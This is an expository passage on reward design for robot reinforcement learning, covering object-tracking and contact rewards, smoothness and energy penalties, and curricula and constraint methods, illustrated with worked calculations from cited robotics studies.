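Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2025) tested a policy with this weakness in *ResMimic*. They had trained it on more than 15,000 clips of human movement, or about 42 hours, and rewarded it only for tracking. In simulation, it succeeded in 40% of attempts at a squatting task with an object and in none at three other tasks, including carrying.

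Zhao and colleagues then trained a second policy for each task, which received the object's position and added small corrections to the first policy's commands. They kept the tracking reward and added two terms. One compares points on the object's surface with where those points were in the recording:

object reward = exp(−λ × sum of the distances between matching points)

The other rewards contact between the object and the body parts that touched it in the recording:

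contact reward = sum over those body parts of exp(−λ / contact force)

The constant λ can differ between the two formulas. The corrected policies succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts at each task, including every attempt at carrying. A real Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, carried 4.5 kg loads using its arms and body.

The average success rate rose from 10% to 92.5%, but we can't credit the whole gain to the new reward terms, because the first policy also couldn't sense the object. The design of the learner mattered too, since fine-tuning the first policy instead of adding corrections to it gave an average success rate of only 7.5%.

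*Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a cleaner test, though on a robot hand rather than a humanoid. The researchers trained the hand to grasp five household objects and removed one reward term at a time, with five training runs per object. Without the reward for making the object follow its reference path, the hand needed far more practice. Without the contact reward, training became unstable and the success rate was lower. Both terms helped even though the hand already had a human movement to follow.

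The recording itself can cause problems because a person and a robot have different proportions. A hand that rested on the box in the recording may end up inside the box or a few centimetres away from it in the robot's reference motion. Zhao and colleagues found that a robot that followed such a reference could knock the object over, and then learned to back away from it. They avoided this by adding simulated forces that pulled the object along its recorded path, then gradually weakening them until the robot had to move the object unaided.

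Their contact reward keeps rising as the robot presses harder, so it never discourages a crushing grip, but the gains shrink. Increasing the force from 10λ to 100λ raises a body part's reward only from 0.90 to 0.99.

### How much the box should count

Adding an object term isn't enough if a robot can earn most of the reward without it. *OmniContact* (2026) uses these reward weights, among others, to train a humanoid to carry objects.

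| Term | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Position of the object | 1.0 |
| Orientation of the object | 1.0 |
| Pattern of contacts at the hands and feet | 1.0 |
| Position of the hands relative to the object | 0.4 |
| Orientation of the hands relative to the object | 0.4 |
| Position of the body parts | 0.2 |
| Orientation of the body parts | 0.2 |

A robot that carries the box perfectly earns 4.2 points per step from these terms. Suppose it drops the box, which lands flat and half a metre from where it should be, and walks on with its arms in the carrying position. It still earns 0.4 for its body, 1.0 for the box's orientation and 0.4 for the orientation of its hands relative to the box. The position term is exp(−0.5²/0.3²), or about 0.06. If the contact term covers two hands and two feet, and only the hands are wrong, it is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The hands' position relative to the box earns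 nothing, so the total is about 2.5, almost 60% of the maximum.

Carrying still earns much more, but an unskilled robot might settle for the 2.5 points, as the Lego arm did when it kept holding its brick. One solution is to stop the attempt, as Zhao and colleagues do if the object strays too far from its path or the robot loses a required contact for more than ten frames in a row.

These object terms also reward the robot for matching the box's recorded position at every moment, not only at the end. A robot that takes a better route, or pauses to let someone pass, therefore loses reward even if it delivers the box safely.

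The final test can be simpler than the training reward. *Workhorse* (2026), which trains humanoids on human demonstrations, counts an attempt as a success if the robot places three boxes within 120 seconds without falling. The full system succeeded in 77 of 100 simulated attempts, and in 64 when something pushed the robot. It also ran on a real G1 humanoid, which recovered from disturbances while moving boxes.

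### Relying less on the recording

A designer can also use the reference motion mainly to get learning started. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this with Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*. In the first stage of training, the simulated robot learned one movement, such as jumping on the spot, with a fixed command. The second stage varied the commands, and the third also varied physical properties of the simulation, such as friction and the robot's mass.

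The reward is a weighted average of terms for tracking the reference, completing the task and moving smoothly. Adding up the published weights gives the following shares.

| Skill and stage | Tracking | Task | Smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking, stage 1 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Walking, stages 2 and 3 | 29% | 46% | 24% |
| Running, stage 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Running, stages 2 and 3 | 32% | 43% | 26% |
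| Jumping, stage 1 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Jumping, stages 2 and 3 | 23% | 52% | 25% |

Li and colleagues describe the general principle as prioritizing tracking at first and the task later. The weights follow this clearly only for jumping. For running the shift is smaller, and for walking the task terms have the largest share from the start, while the share for tracking falls and the share for smoothness rises. The shares are only a rough guide to what drives learning, because the terms also differ in how quickly they fall as the error grows.

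Li and colleagues also changed the rules for ending an attempt, which may have mattered as much as the weights. Early on, the robot tended to stand still, since this earned part of the reward at little risk. They therefore ended an attempt if the feet strayed too far from their height in the reference, so the robot could not stay on the ground throughout a jump. In later stages, they relaxed this limit and tightened the limit on task errors.

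The finished policies could do things their reference motions didn't show. The running policy's only reference was a clip of a person running straight ahead, but the real Cassie could turn while running and covered 400 metres in 2 minutes 34 seconds. The jumping policy had one animation of a jump on the spot, and the robot learned to leap 1.4 metres forwards and to jump onto a surface 0.44 metres high.

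### A manner that no reward per step can express

Some demands on how a robot moves, such as "always go in the same direction", can't be written as a reward at each step, whatever weights the designer chooses. In the simplest example from Abel and colleagues, a robot passes through two states and must use each of two actions exactly once.

Suppose a humanoid shakes hands with two visitors in turn and should use a different hand for each. Its state includes which visitor is in front of it, but not which hand it used before. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for using the left and right hands with the first visitor, and b_L and b_R the rewards with the second.

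| First hand, second hand | Return | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right | a_L + b_R | Yes |
| Right, left | a_R + b_L | Yes |
| Left, left | a_L + b_L | No |
| Right, right | a_R + b_R | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies b_L and b_R by the same number.

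A reference motion avoids this problem by specifying one of the acceptable policies. If the recording shows left then right, and each match earns 1 point, a policy that copies it earns 2. But using the same hand twice earns 1, and right then left earns 0, even though it is just as good as the recording.

Adding a second recording, with the right hand used first and then the left, doesn't solve the problem if the robot's score at each step depends on the closest clip, as in DeepMimic's method for several clips. Either hand then matches one of the recordings at each visitor, so all four policies earn 2. A discriminator that judges two consecutive moments also fails to distinguish the policies, because each handshake looks right by itself. The designer has to include in the state which hand the robot used first.

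Abel and colleagues also checked how common such cases are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and all others worse. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But it works only with a finite list of states, and a humanoid's joint angles vary continuously.

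## Penalties on jerk, effort and energy

If the reward depends only on where the cup ends up, an arm that trembles all the way to the shelf gets the same reward as a steady one. But trembling makes noise, heats the motors and wears out the gears, so designers usually subtract a penalty for abrupt commands, force or energy use.

### Why trained robots jitter

One cause is that a simulated motor never overheats or wears out, however often its command reverses. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, to move at set speeds. When they left energy out of the reward, every policy made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency. They warn that such movements can burn out a real robot's motors.

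Another cause is that full power is often the best choice when effort is free. To cover 100 metres from standstill to standstill as fast as possible, a driver should accelerate flat out and then brake as hard as the car allows. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when it is optimal. Suppose the command a can be anything from −1 to 1 and its effect is proportional to its size. Write λ for how much a small push in the positive direction would improve the rest of the attempt, and c(a) for the cost of effort. The best command is then the one that maximises

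λa − c(a)

| Cost of effort | Best command | When λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 if λ is positive, −1 if negative | 1 |
| \|a\| | +1 if λ is above 1, −1 if below −1, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| a² | λ/2, but never beyond ±1 | 0.2 |

When a robot is almost where it should be, λ hovers around zero. If effort isn't penalized, the best command then keeps switching between full power in opposite directions, whereas with a squared penalty on effort, the best command stays close to zero.

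Seyde and colleagues trained policies that could only choose the extremes, +1 or −1, for each motor. On simulated tasks such as walking and running, with four different learning algorithms, these policies mostly did about as well as ordinary ones. The ordinary policies often chose the extremes too. An exception was a task in which a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it, with a reward that penalised effort. There, the ordinary policy used full power for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

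Extreme commands may work in simulation because heavy limbs can't follow fast changes, so their motion stays smooth, but on a real robot these commands still strain the motors and gears.

The learning method also adds jitter. Xie and colleagues point out that the learner adds random noise to its commands to discover better ones. Some of these jerky commands happen to earn high rewards, and the policy learns to reproduce them.

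### The usual terms

In these formulas, a is the command, q̇ and q̈ are the joints' speeds and accelerations, and τ is the torque. For the cost of transport, E is the energy used, M the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the distance travelled.

| Term | Formula | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action rate | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | Motors and gears, from sudden commands |
| Second difference | ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖² | The same, from sudden changes in how fast the command moves |
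| Joint acceleration | ‖q̈‖² | Joints and frame, from shaking |
| Torque | ‖τ‖² | Motors, from overheating |
| Mechanical power | Σ \|τq̇\| over the joints | Battery charge |
| Cost of transport | E/(Mgd) | Battery charge per metre |

Strictly speaking, jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Most designers penalise one of the first three quantities instead, because they are easier to compute and less sensitive to noise.

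The squares come from optimal control, an older branch of engineering that calculates the best commands from a machine's equations of motion. Its standard cost is

sum over all steps of (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

where x is the machine's deviation from its target state and u is the command. The matrices Q and R set how much each deviation and each command matters. For a single joint, the cost per step is just Qx² + Ru², and a reward is the same formula with a minus sign. If the equations of motion are linear, the best command is proportional to the deviation, so a small error gets a small correction. A larger R makes the corrections gentler.

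The ‖a‖² in Lewis and colleagues' reward, which penalised the arm for its pose, is the second half of this penalty. The action-rate penalty avoids this by squaring the change in the command. Squaring also favours spreading a change over several steps. Moving a target angle by 1 radian in one step gives a penalty of 1, but moving it in ten equal steps gives a total of only 0.1. A penalty on the second difference of the command is zero while the target moves at constant speed.

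Because the action rate depends on the previous command, Seyde and colleagues added that command to the state when they used this term.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists typical weights for robots that learn to walk in Isaac Lab, a widely used simulator. The four-legged ANYmal can earn up to 1.5 points per step for moving and turning at the commanded speeds. It loses 0.01 times its action rate, 0.00000025 times its squared joint accelerations and 0.00001 times its squared torques. These weights are hard to judge without knowing the units and the robot. ANYmal loses 0.16 points when a single joint accelerates at 800 radians per second squared, and the weight on torque is 20 times as large for the smaller Unitree robots.

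### Flipping and swinging

Suppose a robot receives 50 commands per second. A command that flips between +1 and −1 changes by 2 at every step, so its action rate is 4. A command that swings smoothly between the same limits once per second follows the sine wave sin(2πt). Its average action rate is

2 sin²(π/50) ≈ 0.008

or about 500 times less. If all 12 of ANYmal's leg joints flipped like this, the robot would lose 0.48 points per step, nearly a third of what it can earn for following its commands. If they all swung smoothly, it would lose about 0.001.

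The penalty therefore separates the two kinds of movement very well, but its size depends on the control rate.

| Command | Action rate at 50 Hz | Action rate at 100 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips at every step | 4 | 4 |
| Swings once per second | 0.0079 | 0.0020 |

At 100 Hz, the smooth command changes half as much between steps, so its penalty per step falls to a quarter. The reward for speed per step stays the same. If an engineer doubles the control rate and keeps the old weight, the penalty on this swing becomes four times weaker relative to the reward for speed. A penalty on the second difference would become 16 times weaker. Dividing the change in the command by the step length before squaring keeps the penalty on the swing constant, but it quadruples the penalty on flipping at every step.

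### Choosing the weight

Xie and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements, using 30 commands per second and trying three weights on the action rate. The table shows how much of the command signal's energy lay above 10 Hz, which they consider unnatural for a human, and how jerky the resulting movement was. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Weight | Walking, above 10 Hz | Walking, jerk | Backflip, above 10 Hz | Backflip, jerk |
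| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.8% | 134 | 26.6% | 169 |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 134 | 11.8% | 133 |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 134 | 2.8% | 111 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 107 | failed to learn | failed to learn |

For walking, only the largest weight made the body move more smoothly. That weight prevented the humanoid from learning the backflip, while a weight of 0.1 worked well for the flip but made it slower to learn. None of these weights clearly suits a designer who wants one policy for both movements. Xie and colleagues instead limit the policy's sensitivity through a method separate from the reward.

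Smoother commands don't necessarily make a robot more robust. Seyde and colleagues penalised both the size of the commands and changes in them for a simulated two-legged walker and a four-legged runner. The commands became gentler, but the robots coped only slightly better with problems such as noisy or delayed sensors, and the four-legged one did worse at its task.

### How energy can select a gait

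An energy penalty doesn't specify how a robot should place its feet, but it can still affect which gait the robot learns. Fu and colleagues used this reward at each step, with v for the forward speed and v* for its target:

r = −20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power + 20v*

They trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second and to trot at 0.9, moving diagonally opposite legs together. At 1.5 it learned to bounce, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The real A1 used the same gaits. In simulation, the walk took 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller that followed a preset walking pattern. The gap was much smaller for bouncing (90.7 against 93.9).

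Energy alone did not explain the gaits, which also depended on slightly uneven ground. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. When they trained a single policy for all speeds directly, it learned only to walk and trot, even at speeds where trotting wastes energy.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, managed this with one policy by rewarding low energy use per distance:

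r = exp(−power / (1000 × forward speed + 500 × turning speed))

When Liang and colleagues included an energy term in the reward, a real Unitree Go1 walked at low speeds, trotted at medium ones and added short airborne phases above about 1.7 metres per second. Without the term, the policy produced a bouncing gait at every speed. But when they raised the term's weight from 1 to 1.5, the simulated robot stopped moving at commanded speeds above 1.9 metres per second.

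### Removing the gait rules

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, tested how much an energy term can do without any rules for foot placement. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2 on stairs, slopes and rough ground, with four ingredients:

- a reward of up to 1.5 points per step for moving and turning at the commanded speeds
- a penalty on mechanical power, which rose gradually during the first 12,000 rounds of training
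- limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, action rate and body tilt
- a map of the height of the ground around the robot.

In a method called constraints as terminations, when the robot exceeds a limit, the training program cuts its reward for that step and all later ones by up to 25%, depending on the size of the violation. The cut works like a chance that the episode ends there.

They then removed or changed one ingredient at a time. Each row in the table averages 12 training runs, except the last, which averages three. The cost of transport was measured on flat ground. The final column gives the share of steps over the limit, for the joint and limit exceeded most often.

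| Policy | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps over a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| No energy penalty | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Added rules for air time and foot contacts | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| No map of the ground | 1.4 | not measured | 1.4% |
| No limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Limits as ordinary penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |

A cost of transport of 1.18 means that each metre of travel takes as much energy as lifting the robot 1.18 metres. The energy penalty cut this cost by 76% and changed the gait from bounding to trotting. Rules for air time and foot contacts kept the robot bounding and made it less efficient.

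The robot also learned to use energy where it was useful, lifting its feet about 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground. Without the map, it stretched one front leg far ahead to feel for obstacles and made little progress.

Kordos and colleagues trained the robot with several weights on the power penalty, from 0 to at least 0.008, and left everything else unchanged. The robot learned to move at every weight they tried. As the weight rose, its cost of transport kept falling, but its terrain level gradually declined. They chose 0.008, the strongest penalty that still left the robot good at crossing rough ground.

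On the real Go2, however, the efficient policy handled obstacles better, completing a course with 10 cm and 20 cm steps and a ramp in four of five trials, while the policy without the energy penalty failed all five. The second policy probably failed because its bounding gait kept every foot off the ground about a quarter of the time, which left little room for timing errors. In simulation, a 20-millisecond delay raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the error of the efficient policy, which trotted, rose from 0.19 to 0.26. On flat ground, both policies succeeded in every trial on the real robot, and the energy penalty roughly halved the cost of transport, from 1.49 to 0.73.

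Unlike the robots in the two earlier studies, this one trotted at every speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest this is because their penalty isn't divided by distance. That makes sense, because a slow robot uses little power whatever its gait, so it saves few points by switching to a walk.

### Ending the episode to stop paying

Penalties on effort carry the same risk as a penalty on distance to the target, because the robot may fall over early to stop losing points. Under the reward used by Fu and colleagues, at a target speed of 0.9 metres per second, a robot that stands still loses 18 points per step for its speed error, and even one that trots well loses about 1.6 for energy. Falling over ends the episode and prevents further losses, so without the last term in the formula, falling at once would be the best policy.

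The last term, 20v*, is a bonus for staying upright. It equals 18 here, so the robot earns 0 per step for standing still and about 16 for trotting.

Another remedy is to penalise the fall itself. Sabatini and colleagues list a penalty of 200 points for humanoids whose episode ends in failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 2 points per step forever adds up to 200 points, so a fall at the start is worse than carrying on if the robot loses less than 2 points per step. A penalty this large may also discourage the robot from trying anything that risks a fall, such as a jump.

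A designer can also clip the total reward so that it never drops below zero:

r = max(0, task reward − penalties)

The robot then has nothing to gain by falling. But if it gets 0.3 for the task, penalties of 0.5 and 5 both leave it with the minimum total of 0, so it gets no extra reward for moving smoothly enough to cut the penalty from 5 to 0.5. This matters most early in training, when a robot does badly at its task and moves roughly.

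Bounded positive terms, such as the exponentials in DeepMimic's reward, avoid the hard cut-off. Instead of subtracting power/100, for example, the designer adds exp(−power/100), which always lies between 0 and 1. But the curve is again nearly flat at high power. Cutting power from 50 watts to 0 raises the reward by 0.39, while cutting it from 500 to 450 raises it by only 0.004. With the plain penalty, both cuts raise the reward by 0.5. The bounded term is also at its maximum when the robot doesn't move at all.

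Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, argue that bounded positive terms are particularly important with constraints as terminations. That method multiplies the reward by a number below 1 when the robot exceeds a limit. If the reward is −1, multiplying it by 0.75 gives −0.75, so the robot scores higher by breaking the limit. Even when the total is positive, a violation shrinks the penalty for effort just when it should count. If all the terms are positive, a violation always lowers the reward.

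Kordos and colleagues combined an ordinary power penalty with constraints as terminations and still had few violations, possibly because the total reward could stay positive. For a 15 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second, the final penalty is roughly 0.3 points per step for the efficient trot and 1.4 for the bounding gait, while the robot can earn 1.5 points for following its commands. The margin for bounding is so thin that starting with the full penalty might have caused trouble.

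Self-termination might also help explain the failed backflip. Xie and colleagues' learner added noise with a variance of 0.01 to each of 28 joint commands. The difference between two independent noise values has twice that variance, so if the penalty sums over all the joints, the noise alone subtracts an average of 28 × 0.02 = 0.56 per step at a weight of 1. The humanoid can earn at most 1 per step for copying the movement. Early in training, a humanoid that earns less than 0.56 would lose points at every step and do better by falling sooner. Xie and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the weight may simply have penalized the fast movements of a flip too heavily.

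### Moving the roughness elsewhere

A robot can also reduce a penalty without fixing the problem the penalty was meant to address. In Xie and colleagues' walking experiment, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut the share of fast signals in the commands from 8.8% to 5.5%, but the movement stayed just as jerky. Conversely, a penalty on joint acceleration can smooth the movement without smoothing the commands, because a command can flip too fast for the limb to follow.

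Penalties on averages have a similar weakness, because a robot can still score well after a few violent moments if the rest of its movement incurs little penalty. When Kordos and colleagues replaced their limits with ordinary penalties, the robot exceeded its torque limit of 20 newton-metres about 15 times as often, at worst by 37.8 newton-metres. Only one of the three penalty weights they tried led to a stable trot.

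Removing the limits but keeping the energy penalty led to a higher cost of transport than using limits with no energy penalty (1.53 against 1.18). Kordos and colleagues report that the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, with movements that a real Go2 couldn't safely perform.

An energy penalty can undercount the energy a robot uses, depending on how power is calculated. Fu and colleagues added up torque times speed with its sign, so a motor that brakes a moving joint subtracts from the total. If one leg pushes with 50 watts while another brakes with 50 watts, the total is zero. Most robot motors don't recharge the battery when they brake, so Liang and colleagues used absolute values, which give 100 watts in this example.

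Even the absolute formula gives zero for an arm that holds a heavy box without moving, although its motors draw current and heat up. A torque penalty covers this case. Liang and colleagues also found that penalizing energy alone didn't produce good behaviour, so they added penalties for collisions, tilting and rapidly changing commands. Each penalty covers behaviour that the others miss, but adds another weight to choose.

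### Are these motion rewards?

These terms are computed from the robot's commands, joints and motors. But they can also count as outcome rewards, as low torque can, because people care about battery life, wear and noise.

How well this argument works depends on the term. Low energy use is close to something the designer wants for its own sake, and cost of transport even includes the distance achieved. An energy penalty also carries over fairly well to other robots. Kordos and colleagues trained two other four-legged robots in simulation, changing only the motor limits and scaling the energy weight with the robot's mass. Both learned to trot with a cost of transport close to the Go2's. By contrast, none of the three air-time rules they tried on the Go2 led to the efficient gait.

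Even so, mechanical power is only an estimate of battery drain, as the motionless arm shows. On a real robot, the designer could measure the charge used. Noise is also easy to measure with a microphone.

Wear is harder to measure because it builds up over months, and a single attempt causes almost none that a sensor could detect. Most simulators don't model it. Penalties on acceleration and torque therefore stand in for damage that the training program can't measure.

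The penalty on action rate is the furthest from an outcome, because a sudden change in a motor command matters only if it does harm. If the robot had gears that tolerated abrupt commands, the designer could reduce or drop that penalty, but would still want the battery to last.

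## Combining outcome rewards with smoothness terms

If an arm should put a cup on a shelf without trembling, the designer needs a reward for the cup and a penalty for rough movement. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = outcome reward − weight × penalty

If the weight on the smoothness term is too small, the arm trembles, and if it is too large, the arm earns the most reward by staying still. The range of weights that avoids both problems can be narrow, and it shifts as the arm gets better at the task.

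### When standing still wins

Suppose success earns 1 at step T, and the arm succeeds with probability p. Moving costs c per step whether or not the attempt succeeds, and standing still costs nothing. With a discount factor of γ, trying is worth

pγᵀ − c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

The sum in brackets equals (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so trying beats standing still only if

pγᵀ > c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The table gives the largest c for which trying is still worthwhile, with γ = 0.99.

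| Steps to finish the task | Always succeeds (p = 1) | Succeeds 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.0153 | 0.00077 |
| 100 | 0.0058 | 0.00029 |
| 200 | 0.0015 | 0.00008 |

In a task of 100 steps with a penalty of 0.001 per step, a skilled arm earns 0.366 for its success and loses 0.063 to the penalty, after discounting, so it gains overall. An arm that succeeds 5% of the time earns 0.018 on average and loses the same 0.063, so it does better by standing still. It would need a success rate of about 17% to break even. In practice, an unskilled arm also moves more roughly than a skilled one, which makes its penalty per step larger.

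Lowering the weight until trying is worthwhile for a beginner leaves a skilled arm little incentive to move smoothly. At a penalty of 0.00029 per step, the total penalty for an attempt is only 5% of the value of a success, so a skilled arm could gain at most 5% by moving perfectly smoothly. This is true for any T and γ, because at the break-even point the total penalty is exactly p times the value of a success. Increasing the reward for success doesn't help either, since multiplying it by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

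Potential-based shaping doesn't remove the problem, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. But both shaping and demonstrations can help the arm find its first successes sooner, which raises its success rate, p. An arm that starts with a 30% success rate can tolerate six times the penalty of one that starts at 5%.

### Learning the task before the manners

The other way out is to change the weight during training. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which contains terms such as smoothness and effort:

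r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

In the first stage w is 0, so the robot learns the task with no penalties. In the second stage w rises steadily to its final value over 200,000 steps. Raising w also shrinks the task reward, so the ratio w/(1 − w) measures the relative weight of the behaviour terms better than w does. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 increases this ratio ninefold, from 1/3 to 3.

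The second stage begins when the task reward stops improving. The training program averages the task reward over the last 1,000 steps, smooths the resulting curve and fits a straight line to its recent part, using a method that gives less weight to outliers. It switches to the second stage once the slope has stayed below 0.001 for a while. The curve is also flat before the robot has learned anything, so the program does not switch until the average has passed 1.5 times what random actions earned.

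Freitag and colleagues used two learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. They stored each step's task reward and behaviour reward separately and recomputed the total each time they reused the step, because the total that programs normally store would be out of date as soon as w changed. A step with a task reward of 0.8 and a behaviour reward of −0.4 has a total reward of 0.8 in the first stage and 0.5 once w reaches 0.25. This method only works with algorithms that can learn from the actions of an older policy.

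They compared this two-stage training with training on the full reward from the start, in simulation and with three random seeds per setting. On four robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, with a final weight of 0.25, the average success rate rose from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a mobile robot that had to drive to a goal around obstacles, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three final weights. On one task, a simulated finger that had to spin an object didn't learn to do so at all with the full reward, but learned it almost perfectly in two stages.

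The method didn't always help. On an easier finger task, the robot did worse with two stages than with one. At a final weight of 0.75, both methods ended with success rates near zero on ManiSkill3, and the reason may have been that the penalty was above the inequality's limit for p = 1. Above that limit, standing still is the best policy even for an expert, so a robot that has learned the task will learn to stop doing it. The first stage only gets the robot past the much lower limit for beginners.

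Freitag and colleagues call the reuse of old samples critical for stable training, but their own test found a weaker effect. When they emptied the store at the switch, training became less steady but reached a similar final performance. This test had only two seeds and two tasks, and because w changed slowly, the store soon refilled with useful samples. The exact timing of the switch also mattered little. Fixed switches after 500,000 or a million steps worked about as well as the automatic rule, and even a switch after 250,000 steps, which was too early, beat training on the full reward from the start.

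Freitag and colleagues made an exception for the mobile robot, keeping its 10-point reward for reaching the goal outside the weighting formula. When they included it, the second stage reduced that reward, and with SAC the robot earned more by driving smoothly than by reaching the goal.

Even with the exception, the formula still gives the robot some incentive to take longer. At w = 0.5, a robot that holds the target speed without accelerating earns 0.5 points per step from those two terms, so 20 such steps earn as much as reaching the goal. This may be why TD3, when trained on the full reward from the start, tended toward small actions and slightly longer episodes. It often earned a higher total reward than the two-stage version without succeeding more often, so total reward is a poor way to compare the two.

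Changing the weight during training has been tried before, with mixed results. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of self-driving trucks that shares one author with their paper and found reward curricula largely ineffective. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method for simulated walking, Effort Weight Adaptation, which automatically adjusts the weight on effort during training.

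### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer can also put effort outside the reward and set a limit on it:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ b

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected effort and b is the limit on effort. The limit is easier to choose than a weight because it has units. An engineer can work out how many watts a battery can supply, but it is hard to say whether a weight should be 0.01 or 0.05.

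The best-known way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on each unit of effort and adjusts the price during training. The program repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on J_R − λ(J_C − b).
2. Measure how much effort the new policy uses.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + β(J_C − b)), where β is a small step size.

If the limit is 60 joules, β is 0.001 and the robot uses 90 joules, the penalty weight rises by 0.03. If the robot then uses 50 joules, the weight falls by 0.01.

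The weight on the energy penalty usually starts at zero, so the robot can explore freely early in training, as in the first stage of the curriculum. But if the robot exceeds the energy limit for a long time before it succeeds, the weight keeps rising, and standing still can become the best choice again. The weight would then fall, because a motionless robot is well under the limit, and the robot could try moving again.

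Once λ settles, the robot is maximising an ordinary weighted sum with λ as the weight. In the standard theory, the best policy within the limit is also among the best policies for that sum, so the right fixed weight would also allow any behaviour the limit produces. Using a limit automates the search for the weight and keeps the weight low while the robot is still learning. Osei described the repair to the cleaning robot as constrained learning, but fixed λ at 2, which made it an ordinary weight, and used demonstrations for half of every training batch. That experiment therefore provides little evidence about constrained learning.

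Constraints became popular for legged robots after *Not Only Rewards but Also Constraints* (Kim et al., 2023) turned most of the usual penalties into limits. It used a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the robot approaches a limit.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the Lagrangian method on BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. They limited the energy its motors used and how far its left and right steps could differ. For comparison, they trained policies with nine fixed weights on energy, from 0.001 to 0.1. None gave a satisfactory trade-off between energy use and stability over ten random seeds. Small weights saved no energy, and large ones made the robot unstable, so it often fell. The Lagrangian method met the limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode while keeping the robot upright. On the real robot, they report about 2.3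 times lower energy use than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

(The update for λ printed in *ECO* has a minus sign where step 3 has a plus. That would make energy cheaper whenever the robot used too much, so it is presumably a misprint.)

Huang and colleagues also tried other ways to enforce the same limits. A logarithmic barrier with a coefficient of 1 did not meet the energy limit, and raising the coefficient to 10 met the limit but shortened the episodes, so this method still had a weight to tune. The Lagrangian method needed less tuning, but someone still has to find the limit. Huang and colleagues lowered it step by step, with about four hours of training per attempt, and used a different limit for each walking speed.

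The reward in *ECO* still has twelve weighted terms, one of which penalises abrupt commands. *ECO* reports that training became less stable as more terms were turned into limits, and suggests that a humanoid has fewer acceptable ways of moving than a four-legged robot. This is good evidence for limiting energy, but it doesn't show that limits can replace the other weights.

Freitag and colleagues object to limits for a different reason. They argue that energy use and smoothness often have no natural threshold, because less effort is always better. Under a limit of 60 joules, a robot that uses 59 gains nothing by getting down to 40.

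### Cutting the reward when the robot exceeds a limit

Constraints as terminations, the method that Kordos and colleagues used for their four-legged robot, needs no price. Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each limit that the robot exceeds, the cut to its reward is

δ = p_max × min(1, excess / largest recent excess)

Only the largest cut, δ, counts at each step, and the robot keeps a share 1 − δ of its reward from then on. For example, if the torque limit is 20 newton-metres and the robot applies 25, the excess is 5. If the largest recent excess is 10 and p_max is 25%, the cut is 12.5%. Five such steps in a row leave the robot with about 51% of its later reward.

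Multiplying a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 can't make it negative, so if the robot is rewarded only for success, trying is never worse than standing still. But a robot early in training that exceeded the limit in this way for all 100 steps of an attempt would keep less than two millionths of its reward for succeeding, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. If p_max were 5%, it would keep about 8%. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues start p_max at 5% and raise it to 25% over the first 60% of training, to keep the robot from becoming too cautious early on.

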